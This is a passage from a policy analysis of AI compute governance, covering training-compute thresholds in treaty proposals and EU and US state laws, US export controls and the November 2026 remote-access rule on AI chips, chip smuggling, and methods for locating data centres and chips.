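Treaty proposals use compute thresholds to forbid training altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a figure:

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on computing speed above | Licence or monitoring of speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
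| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | None | 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The compute thresholds for the bans differ by a factor of a thousand. At the same rental prices, the lowest would stop training runs costing about $5 million, which many start-ups could afford. The highest would stop only runs costing about $5 billion. Scher and colleagues would also ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP and monitor runs costing as little as $52,000.

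Two proposals limit total compute to 10²⁷ operations but would have different effects because of their speed limits. Miotti and colleagues would limit speed to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s. A cluster with that theoretical speed, running at full capacity, would need 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to reach 10²⁷ operations, so the speed limit would stop most developers long before the limit on total compute did. Aguirre allows ten times the speed, so the same run would take about 116 days and the limit on total compute would matter much more.

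The limit of 16 chips is low, but 16 H100s at full speed would reach Scher and colleagues' monitoring level of 10²² operations in about a week, and the level they would ban outright in two years. A group with a few such clusters could break the ban within months, so enforcing a treaty with this limit requires tracking very small installations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden facilities is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as thresholds come down.

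### Which models are above the lines

Three models with known or widely used compute figures show how much the choice of threshold matters. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The other two models are Llama 3.1-405B, for which the figure is total compute, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for which it is total pre-training compute.

| Model | Training compute | EU presumption of systemic risk | US state laws | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre |
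|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered | Banned | Banned | Licence needed |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Covered | Not covered | Banned | Banned | Licence needed |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Just below | Not covered | Banned | Allowed | No licence needed |

The last column covers only total compute. Meta's cluster for Llama had a peak speed of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so it would also have exceeded Miotti and colleagues' speed limit.

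The American state laws thus leave out all three, including models that European law presumes to pose systemic risk. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that "only a handful" of models are above 10²⁶ and that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

These forecasts are weak evidence because the briefing doesn't name the analysts or give a range. They also imply an odd slowdown, from a roughly sixfold increase in the first year or so (a handful to 30) to growth of about 1.9 times a year over the next three years (30 to 200). Perhaps the present count and the forecasts come from different people using different methods. The present count is also uncertain because developers keep most of these totals secret.

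The same forecasts allow a rough guess for the European threshold of 10²⁵. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, as it has on average since 2010, it rises tenfold in about 1.7 years. The number of models above 10²⁵ should therefore reach any given level about 1.7 years before the number above 10²⁶ does. Roughly 30 models would then exceed the European threshold by sometime between spring 2025 and spring 2026, and more than 200 by 2028 or early 2029. The guess assumes that trailing developers increase their compute as fast as the leaders do, and it includes models that nobody uses any more.

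A fixed threshold will gradually stop distinguishing the leading models from the rest. Belfield thinks a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is possible by 2030, which is 2,000 times the American threshold and 20,000 times the European one. A regulator set up to read a handful of reports would receive hundreds, many about models far behind the frontier.

### How fast a fixed line erodes

Better algorithms create the opposite problem. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* every year, a capability that needs *C*₀ operations today will need only *C*₁ after

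*t* = log(*C*₀/*C*₁) / log *g*

years. Over the published range of *g*, from three to sixty, this gives:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a capability to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

Legislatures work slowly by comparison. Illinois's state agency can first recommend changes to the law in an annual report about two and a half years after the signing. By then, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations when the governor signed would take about 6.5 × 10²⁴ at the threefold rate, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ at the sixfold rate. Both figures are also below the European threshold.

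Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek V4-Pro suggest how this might happen. If the models were two years apart and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, V4-Pro's 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations would be equivalent to about 8.5 × 10²⁵ with the older methods, more than twice what Meta used for Llama. The European presumption would then cover the weaker model but not the stronger one. This is only an illustration, because two developers rarely have equally good algorithms and a general rate of improvement is a poor guide to any particular pair of models.

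Writers disagree about whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. Belfield says people intended to raise the 10²⁶ threshold so that it would keep covering only a few frontier systems. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues, who defend the European approach, recommend raising its threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a threshold must fall to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities.

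Tracking the largest training runs and covering a fixed level of capability require moving a threshold in opposite directions. Suppose it starts at 10²⁶. To keep pace with the largest runs, it would have to rise fourfold a year, reaching 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years. To keep covering the same capability, it would have to fall to a third of its level each year, reaching 1.1 × 10²⁵. The two resulting thresholds would differ by a factor of 144. A threshold left at 10²⁶ would catch many models that were no longer near the frontier and miss newer ones with the capabilities that first worried legislators.

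The state laws seem intended both to track the leading models and to prevent a fixed amount of harm. They refer to frontier models, which suggests a threshold that rises with the leaders. But they define catastrophic risk as a fixed amount of harm, such as 50 deaths, which suggests a threshold that falls as better algorithms make equally dangerous models possible with less computing power. Society's defences may improve too, however. A model that could find dangerous flaws in today's software may be fairly harmless once defenders have used stronger models to repair them. How far the threshold should fall therefore depends on the danger in question and can't be calculated from algorithmic progress alone.

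In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### Is compute a good enough proxy?

Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she calls them shortsighted because they rely on a stable relationship between training compute and risk. She thinks the relationship is unstable and that more compute does not always bring more risk. Much of the risk depends on how people use a model after training, which the thresholds do not account for.

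Bommasani and colleagues accept most of the specific complaints about compute thresholds. Models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, so one threshold cannot suit them all. Compute also doesn't measure how widely people use a model, and a mediocre model used to decide who gets a job or a loan may do more harm than a highly capable one that few people use. The team received more than 60 responses to its published draft. Some respondents considered compute thresholds useful and necessary, and others wanted the draft to reject them more strongly, but everyone who commented on the thresholds agreed that they had significant flaws.

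Defenders such as Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold only has to select models for a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues agree that compute may work best as an easy-to-apply first filter and should not be used alone. According to Ansari, Pistillo and co-authors are also sympathetic to thresholds as a practical tool, provided that regulators also test models' capabilities and keep monitoring them after release.

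This reply works well for harmless models that the filter catches, because writing a report or running some tests is a fairly small burden on the developer. But a dangerous model that the filter misses never gets the closer look, so better tests at the second stage can't correct the error. Hooker's objection is most serious for these missed models, and algorithmic progress will produce more of them.

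A law can deal with this by also covering models on grounds other than compute. Under the EU AI Act, the regulator can also consider a model's number of parameters, training data, results in capability tests and reach, for instance whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a model that may pose systemic risk even if it falls below every numerical threshold. V4-Pro, at 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could therefore still face the heavier European duties if its abilities or reach justified them.

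New York and Illinois have no equivalent. Their definitions of a frontier model depend on compute alone, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations falls outside them even if tests show that it can help somebody build a weapon. Illinois encourages but does not require developers to report serious incidents with such models. The argument for compute as a first filter fits the European law much better than these two laws, which use compute as the only filter for most purposes.

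Replacing compute thresholds with capability tests would also be difficult. Bommasani and colleagues consider such tests promising and better aligned with the aim of preventing misuse, but ask which are trustworthy enough to carry legal consequences. A developer would also learn its results only after training, and it might have needed better security before then. A sensible law would probably use compute to trigger duties that begin before or during training, and test results to trigger those that begin afterwards.

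### Compute spent after training

Every threshold in these laws counts only the computation used to make a model, not to run it. Ansari compared the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the British code of practice in September 2026 and found that none of them mentions inference. The definitions in the New York and Illinois laws also mention only training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

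This matters because a trained model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts and the user can test each one. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, without any change to the model.

Having a model attempt a problem 50 times takes very little extra compute. Running a model like V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, takes about 10¹¹ operations per token. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, all 50 take about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. The European threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is 200 million times larger. Repeated attempts help most where answers are easy to check, as when someone is looking for a flaw in a program. They help much less where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, or where each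 failed attempt is expensive or dangerous.

Ansari reports that Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an already trained model, and using inference heavily. Rules about what counts toward the training total can cover the first three, at least on paper, but not heavy inference, because the developer does no further training.

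Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes up the difference with extra computation during inference. The second model would fall below every threshold in force except the EU's 10²³ for general-purpose models. Ansari presents this as a possibility, not a measurement of any named model, and the saving surely varies from task to task. The claim that training compute alone no longer determines capability is well supported, but a hundredfold saving is much less certain.

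Some of the laws' duties concern how models are used, but inference doesn't count toward the thresholds that trigger them. A large developer above the New York or Illinois threshold must assess the risks of using its models internally, which would naturally include giving them a lot of computing time. A developer below the threshold has no such duty, however much inference it buys.

Adding inference to the training total would be a poor fix, because the threshold would then mostly measure how much a model is used. A service that generated a trillion tokens a day with a model of V4-Pro's size would use about 10²³ operations daily and pass 10²⁵ in a little over three months. Usage may be worth measuring for other reasons, but someone who made 50 attempts at one dangerous problem would add almost nothing to the total.

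A rule aimed at that person would have to look at individual customers or queries. Ansari sees cloud companies as the obvious place to apply such a rule because they already serve much of the world's inference. But checking customers is harder for inference than for training, because a training run is a long job for one large customer, while inference involves a huge number of small requests, many of them from other programs. Monitoring these requests would also intrude on users' privacy far more than recording training runs, and it would miss anyone running an open model on their own machine.

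## The record of keeping chips and computing time from excluded users

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to try to keep advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, including chips already sold abroad. These controls are the longest test of whether a state can exclude people from hardware it does not hold. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), sellers needed a licence to ship these chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply a company anywhere if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Without this second requirement, a Chinese company could have had the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Europe.

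### Chips designed to stay under the limit

The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that reached both 4,800 in the units of arithmetic performance now called TPP and 600 gigabytes a second in the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic just as fast but had links of only 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, a similarly modified version of the H100. Slower links can slow down a large cluster, but DeepSeek was still able to train its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

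A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the limit on links with one on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP was 1.3% below 2,400, the level at which a chip of its density needed a licence. Both times, Nvidia reduced what BIS measured and kept as much of everything else as possible, including the H20's fast memory.

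The US government later relaxed the exclusion. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Washington has allowed limited shipments of the H200 to China under licence. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the 2022 limit. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of a licensed product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its users to avoid renting the chips to anyone the United States has barred.

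China can therefore lawfully buy some chips that it could not have bought in 2023. The controls still bar the newer Blackwell generation, so evidence about those chips is now the best guide to whether exclusion works.

### Smuggled chips and prosecutions

Outsiders have to infer the number of smuggled chips from evidence such as trade statistics, court cases and resellers' offers, so their estimates span a very wide range. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

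Prosecutors have dealt with far fewer chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case over exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people over shipments that included about 400 A100s.

At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the Texas case involved about 5,300 chips. That is 4% of the median estimate for 2024 but more than half of the lowest, so the case could represent a small part of the trade or most of it. These comparisons are rough because the periods don't match exactly and some of the chips never arrived.

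The penalties look weak if detection is this rare. The Texas company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain, which deters only smugglers who expect to be caught more than half the time. Its owner also faced up to ten years in prison, which probably worries a small trader more than the fine does. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill on whistleblowers who report breaches of export controls. Insiders already know where the chips went, so they could raise the chance of detection more cheaply than inspectors can.

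The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has forecast that smuggled chips would supply 7% of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. This share depends on more than the number of chips smuggled in a year, because older smuggled chips stay in use and the total grows as companies add chips from other sources.

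It can also be hard to tell smuggling from ordinary business. The Tech Portal reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and runs data centres in Malaysia. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes it as a supplier of computing power to Chinese companies from Southeast Asian data centres. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which it denies. At an assumed $40,000 a chip, its purchases would amount to 120,000 chips, nearly as many as the median estimate of all smuggling in 2024. An estimate for the region therefore depends heavily on whether such a company's chips count as smuggled or as rented out.

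### Renting instead of buying

Remote access lets people use a chip without possessing it. BIS took the view in January 2009 that its rules did not cover cloud computing capacity, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Hardly anyone was thinking about AI training in 2009, but after 2022 remote access became a way for excluded users to use chips they could not buy.

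Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips, with imports well above what the size of their economies would suggest, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of those chips probably continued on to China. But a company that could apparently sell computing time to Chinese customers legally had less reason to risk smuggling.

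The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The institute expected that share to reach about a third by the end of 2027, more than four times its forecast for smuggling. Most of the leakage it identified therefore went through a gap in the rules that customs enforcement could not close.

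The total computing power available to Chinese companies is as hard to observe as the amount they rent, so both quantities behind the 24% are uncertain. If China had a fifth more compute than the institute thought, and its estimate of the rented amount were correct, the share would be 20%.

If the figures are accurate, losing all the rented capacity would leave Chinese companies with 76% of their computing capacity. They would need to expand what remained by almost a third to make up the loss. Assuming their total had been doubling every year, the loss would set them back by about five months. The effect on the leading developers could be greater, since the rented machines include chips better than any they can legally buy.

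Rented capacity is also easier to take back than smuggled chips, because the data-centre operator can close the customer's account and has a reason to do so if it wants to buy more chips from Nvidia.

### The limit in the November 2026 rule

The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides or will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from restricted countries. These countries are Macau and those under American arms embargoes. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

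A volume is significant above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. National Law Review converts this into current hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

In the newest hardware, then, the limit is a handful of cabinets. The amount of work they can do is easier to judge from the hardware formula. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s running for a year at 16 bits perform

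*C* = 758 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is practically the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. At 8 bits and the same utilisation, the chips would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. At 16 bits, they would need more than ten years to reach the American states' threshold of 10²⁶.

A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power without a licence for a substantial training run, if it is willing to wait. Finishing V4-Pro's pre-training in two months instead of a year would take about 4,500 H100s, six times the limit. Renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $37 million at the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues assumed in 2024, so the rule does not affect universities, small companies and most commercial users.

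The limit is stricter than the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but which was never enforced. That rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The new limit applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use at any time, rather than to purchases in a year.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting its capacity among several buildings, because the rule adds up the capacity of *linked data centres*, meaning sites connected physically or digitally so that they can share work as a single pool. Unlinked sites count separately, so a company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, 7,000 in total, without any provider exceeding the limit. If the company then joined them over the internet for one training run, BIS could argue that the sites had become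 linked, but the providers might not know.

Law firms also describe the total differently. WilmerHale reads it as the computing power that all restricted companies together receive from a data centre or linked group. Katten describes it as the amount supplied to "a" restricted company and suggests tracking use by customer group. Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups renting 100 H100s each from one operator would exceed the limit on WilmerHale's reading but not on Katten's.

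### Whose use counts

Whether a company's computing time counts as Chinese depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts, but a French company that employs a Chinese engineer does not.

The rule also covers computing power that restricted companies obtain through someone else. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS intends to include any customer based in an unrestricted country who trains models for a restricted company, helps train them, or provides models to one. Otherwise, a Chinese developer could hire a foreign company to rent the chips. But the category of customers who provide models could be very broad. If a Thai software company serves a thousand clients and two are Chinese, it is unclear how much of its computing time should count.

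The controls apply to exports and to changes in use within a foreign country, so they do not cover the many chips in American data centres, as National Law Review points out. A Chinese company barred from renting 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could, under this rule, rent them in Texas. The American government has other ways to influence a domestic provider, but the rule itself does not restrict access in the country where the most advanced chips are easiest to find.

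### Checking the customer's customers

Export rules generally require a seller to act on what it knows, which gives careless sellers an advantage because careful ones discover reasons to refuse. The November rule tries to remove that advantage. A chip supplier must obtain information about how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

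The checks also have to continue after the sale, because a data centre can change its customers without moving any chips. BIS treats a switch to forbidden customers as a "transfer (in-country)" that needs its permission. Whoever holds the hardware must get that permission, even if they had no part in importing it. National Law Review (2026) adds that a supplier shipping without a licence must tell the recipient about this requirement.

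These duties could turn hardware suppliers into something like inspectors, and the suppliers have a strong reason to cooperate because they can't easily sell to a secretive data centre. The system is weaker against false information. A supplier in California can read a Malaysian operator's customer list, but it can't easily tell whether one of the customers is a front. After the chips arrive, BIS depends on the operator to report changes in its own business, though reporting one could lose it a large customer.

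Operators that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those without one "face future export restrictions", according to BIS. This threat works less well on a company that already has all the chips it wants than on one that wants next year's chips, although Mint reports that violators also risk fines, criminal charges and a place on an American trade blacklist.

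Under the rule, BIS will consider each licence application on its merits, whereas its default for direct sales to restricted companies is to refuse, except for some less powerful chips. BIS could therefore close off remote access almost entirely or allow much of it to continue without changing the rule. It can also tighten the rule for particular buyers by notifying a supplier that certain shipments need a licence.

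### Five more countries

The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher there than elsewhere. Holland & Knight also reports a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries if the supplier reports each month. The reports list the parties and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review. This is part of what a chip registry would record, but the list does not include serial numbers.

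WilmerHale notes that the limit on remote access also applies to data centres that American companies run abroad.

The United States depends on these governments for help but is also threatening them. BIS says it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in its export system. According to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026), Singapore's government replied that it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, and said it was discussing the details with American officials. That reply does not commit the government to inspecting data centres.

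### The exception for recommender systems

Chinese retailers and social media companies use a great deal of computing power to decide which products or videos to show people. BIS considers these systems less dangerous and exempts them. To qualify, a system must be designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify. The supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP it receives and what checks the supplier made.

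The exception allows ordinary business abroad to continue, but applying it depends on knowing what the chips are being used for. A customer's description of its work is evidence of its plans, but the customer could later switch to training a language model without even changing the rental contract.

BIS's explanation of the exception is also contradictory. According to Katten, the rule exempts data centres that serve qualifying recommender systems, but BIS writes elsewhere in the introduction that existing operators may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it. Comments on the rule are due by 19 January 2027, so BIS could correct this before the February deadline.

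### Whether BIS had the power to issue the rule

The dispute over authority is about whether BIS is regulating chips or a service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control goods, software and technology. BIS calls the new rule "a logical extension of existing controls" because it applies to chips based on their destination and use. In this view, an operator that starts serving a forbidden customer has put a controlled item to a forbidden use, even though the chip hasn't moved.

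The argument against this starts with BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing and its support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the controls to remote access. WilmerHale infers from that support that BIS apparently thought it needed a change in the law. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced the bill in 2025, told Congress that the existing controls did not apply to remote access. The House passed the bill but it has not become law, so BIS has now claimed by regulation much of what the bill was meant to provide.

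The rule's licence requirement for chips on their way to a data centre concerns a shipment, which export controls ordinarily cover. The rule's duty on operators that already have their chips is harder to defend. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

BIS's October 2023 rule restricted supplying chips "for" a company from a restricted country. BIS now maintains that the rule always covered data centres in which such a company was the buyer or used more than half of the computing power. On that reading, an operator that leased 60% of its cluster to a Chinese company in 2024 may have broken the law. BIS advises such operators to report themselves, and Katten advises them to speak to a lawyer first. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable".

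A court would have to weigh this reading against the 2009 and 2014 guidance. In the meantime, the uncertainty may deter some operators, because they could lose their supply of chips by fighting BIS, even if they won.

BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that somebody else wrote, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to act. Such a disagreement matters for enforcement because BIS will have to decide on the licences and pursue violators. A statute would be harder for a later administration to abandon. Senators are also considering bills to let Congress review chip sales to China and to have the Commerce Department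 track chips.

### What China can make for itself

American controls reach foreign companies because so few of them can make advanced chips. The November rule relies on this concentration to block another route, in which a Chinese company designs a chip and has it made abroad. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer is from one of the restricted countries or the five newly controlled ones. It also requires a licence to supply certain chips for any designer that BIS has not approved or authorised.

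TSMC makes most of the leading chips, so BIS needs the cooperation of very few manufacturers. The burden falls partly on companies the rules don't target. Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers, who cannot qualify as authorised designers and must get BIS's approval.

Concentration does much less to restrict chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese customers. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, can produce them without American permission. The United States can only try to keep SMIC and its suppliers from getting the machines and materials they need. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes how BIS extended its controls in December 2024 to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor.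 This memory also comes from very few companies, so a shortage can limit Chinese production even when processors are available.

The Institute for Progress forecasts imply an upper limit on domestic production's share of China's advanced compute. If nearly a third of that compute came from renting abroad by the end of 2027 and 7% from smuggling, about 60% would come from other sources, including both Chinese chips and foreign chips bought before the controls or under licence. Perfect enforcement against renting and smuggling would then remove about 40% of the total, and Chinese companies would have to expand their other sources by about two thirds to make up the loss.

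Domestic production may also grow in response to the controls. Higher demand for Chinese chips gives Chinese factories more money and experience, though it does not give them lithography machines.

Supplies of gallium, germanium and antimony are concentrated in China, which can restrict their export. Manufacturers need them for products ranging from chips to military equipment. On 24 November 2026 China extended a pause on such restrictions, according to The Straits Times. Its Commerce Ministry had said the new American rule violated understandings between the two presidents and had warned of countermeasures. The risk of retaliation gives the United States a reason to enforce its rule gently.

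### Have the controls worked?

Supporters can point to Chinese companies' efforts to secure more capacity in overseas data centres before the November rule, described in a Reuters report cited by The Tech Portal. Renting chips abroad makes a company's research depend on a foreign owner and, as it turned out, on the American government. Companies would be unlikely to accept this on such a scale if they could buy equally good chips at home, so the controls had evidently made good chips scarce there.

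Critics who want tougher controls draw the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. They argue that four years after the first rule, Chinese developers could still use the chips it was meant to deny them. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The claim comes from a social media post, not an audit. Even if it is right, the developers may have rented the chips abroad, which would show that the rule was too narrow, not that its enforcement had failed.

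Nvidia has argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. The company has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but the argument is a serious one, because customers who cannot rent American hardware will spend their money elsewhere, and that money could go to Chinese suppliers. The size of this risk depends on how quickly those suppliers can increase production, and they face shortages that more customers alone won't fix.

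The two sides also judge the controls against different aims. The controls failed if the aim was to keep Chinese developers from using any restricted chips, but they probably succeeded if it was to leave those developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have had. Nobody can say how much less without knowing what Chinese companies would have bought in an open market. The training compute of Chinese models is poor evidence of the effect. V4-Pro took only a quarter of the training compute of Meta's older Llama 3.1-405B, which is equally consistent with scarce chips and with a more efficient way to train.

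Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Mint that he expects the November rule to be "a pretty big shift" even with half-hearted enforcement. He may well be right about the data centres that large operators run openly, since those operators have the most to lose. Because computing time is rivalrous, the capacity that Chinese customers give up would become available to others, probably including American companies. Operators would not be left with idle machines, which makes it easier for them to comply.

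Mint also warns that owners of Malaysian chips may rush to smuggle them into China before the rule takes effect. Washington is sending more export-control officers to its embassies, partly to prevent this. A fall in the rented share after February 2027 would therefore not by itself show that the rule had excluded anyone. If half of the rented chips were smuggled into China, official records would show Chinese customers leaving Malaysian data centres, but Chinese companies would still have half of that computing power, and no American rule could take it away.

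## Finding data centres and locating chips

If the chips in a Malaysian data centre were moved to China, a government could find out in two ways. It could look for the building they went into, which requires nobody's permission but works only for large buildings. Or it could check the chips' location over a network, which works even for a single chip but requires help from the manufacturer and some cooperation from the holder.

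### Searching from outside

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data centre needs a lot of cooling equipment. Most of this equipment is on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it, and the amount roughly indicates how much power the site uses. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts also needs a high-voltage connection, which its owner must arrange with the local electricity company. The owner usually applies for building permits too, and may describe the project to investors.

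Epoch AI combines these clues to catalogue the largest AI data centres. Its researchers find candidates through public sources and earlier research, then confirm the details with permits, company documents and satellite images, as Koopmanschap and Barten describe. According to figures they take from Epoch, the catalogued sites hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or roughly 3 million.

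Epoch looked only for sites large and visible enough to verify from public sources, so that 15% is not a detection rate. Most of the other 17 million chips are presumably in ordinary data centres that nobody has tried to catalogue. The figure also doesn't show how many large sites Epoch missed.

A second, independent search would help to estimate how many sites the first one missed. Suppose one team finds 100 large sites and another finds 80, and 64 sites are on both lists. The second team found 64% of the first team's sites, so its 80 are probably about 64% of all sites, which puts the total at about 125. The two lists together contain 116 sites, so both teams probably missed about nine. Biologists estimate wild animal populations in the same way. But two teams using the same permits and images will tend to miss the same sites, and the estimate won't include a site that somebody has hidden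 from both.

### Tracing chips to their owners

Sales records reveal more about who owns chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

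A gap of a million chips is 5% of the total, compared with the 1% error that the IAEA expects at a plutonium plant, even though chips are easier to count. The chip figures are less accurate because chip holders have no duty to show their chips to anyone. A registry and audits could make the error much smaller.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, since a million H100s running at 40% utilisation would perform 10²⁶ operations in three days. But they would also draw more than a gigawatt, so hiding them all in one place would be extremely difficult. The more realistic worry is a few tens of thousands of chips in an unremarkable building. Ownership records may not help find them, because knowing that a company bought 50,000 chips does not reveal where it put them.

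### How small a site satellites can find

The evidence for a lower limit on the size of detectable data centres comes mainly from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to identify them in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts (enough for very roughly 10,000 H100s) and missed all four smaller ones.

Four sites is a small sample, and a classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The four also had capacities of only 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test provides no information about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit relies on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better than published research.

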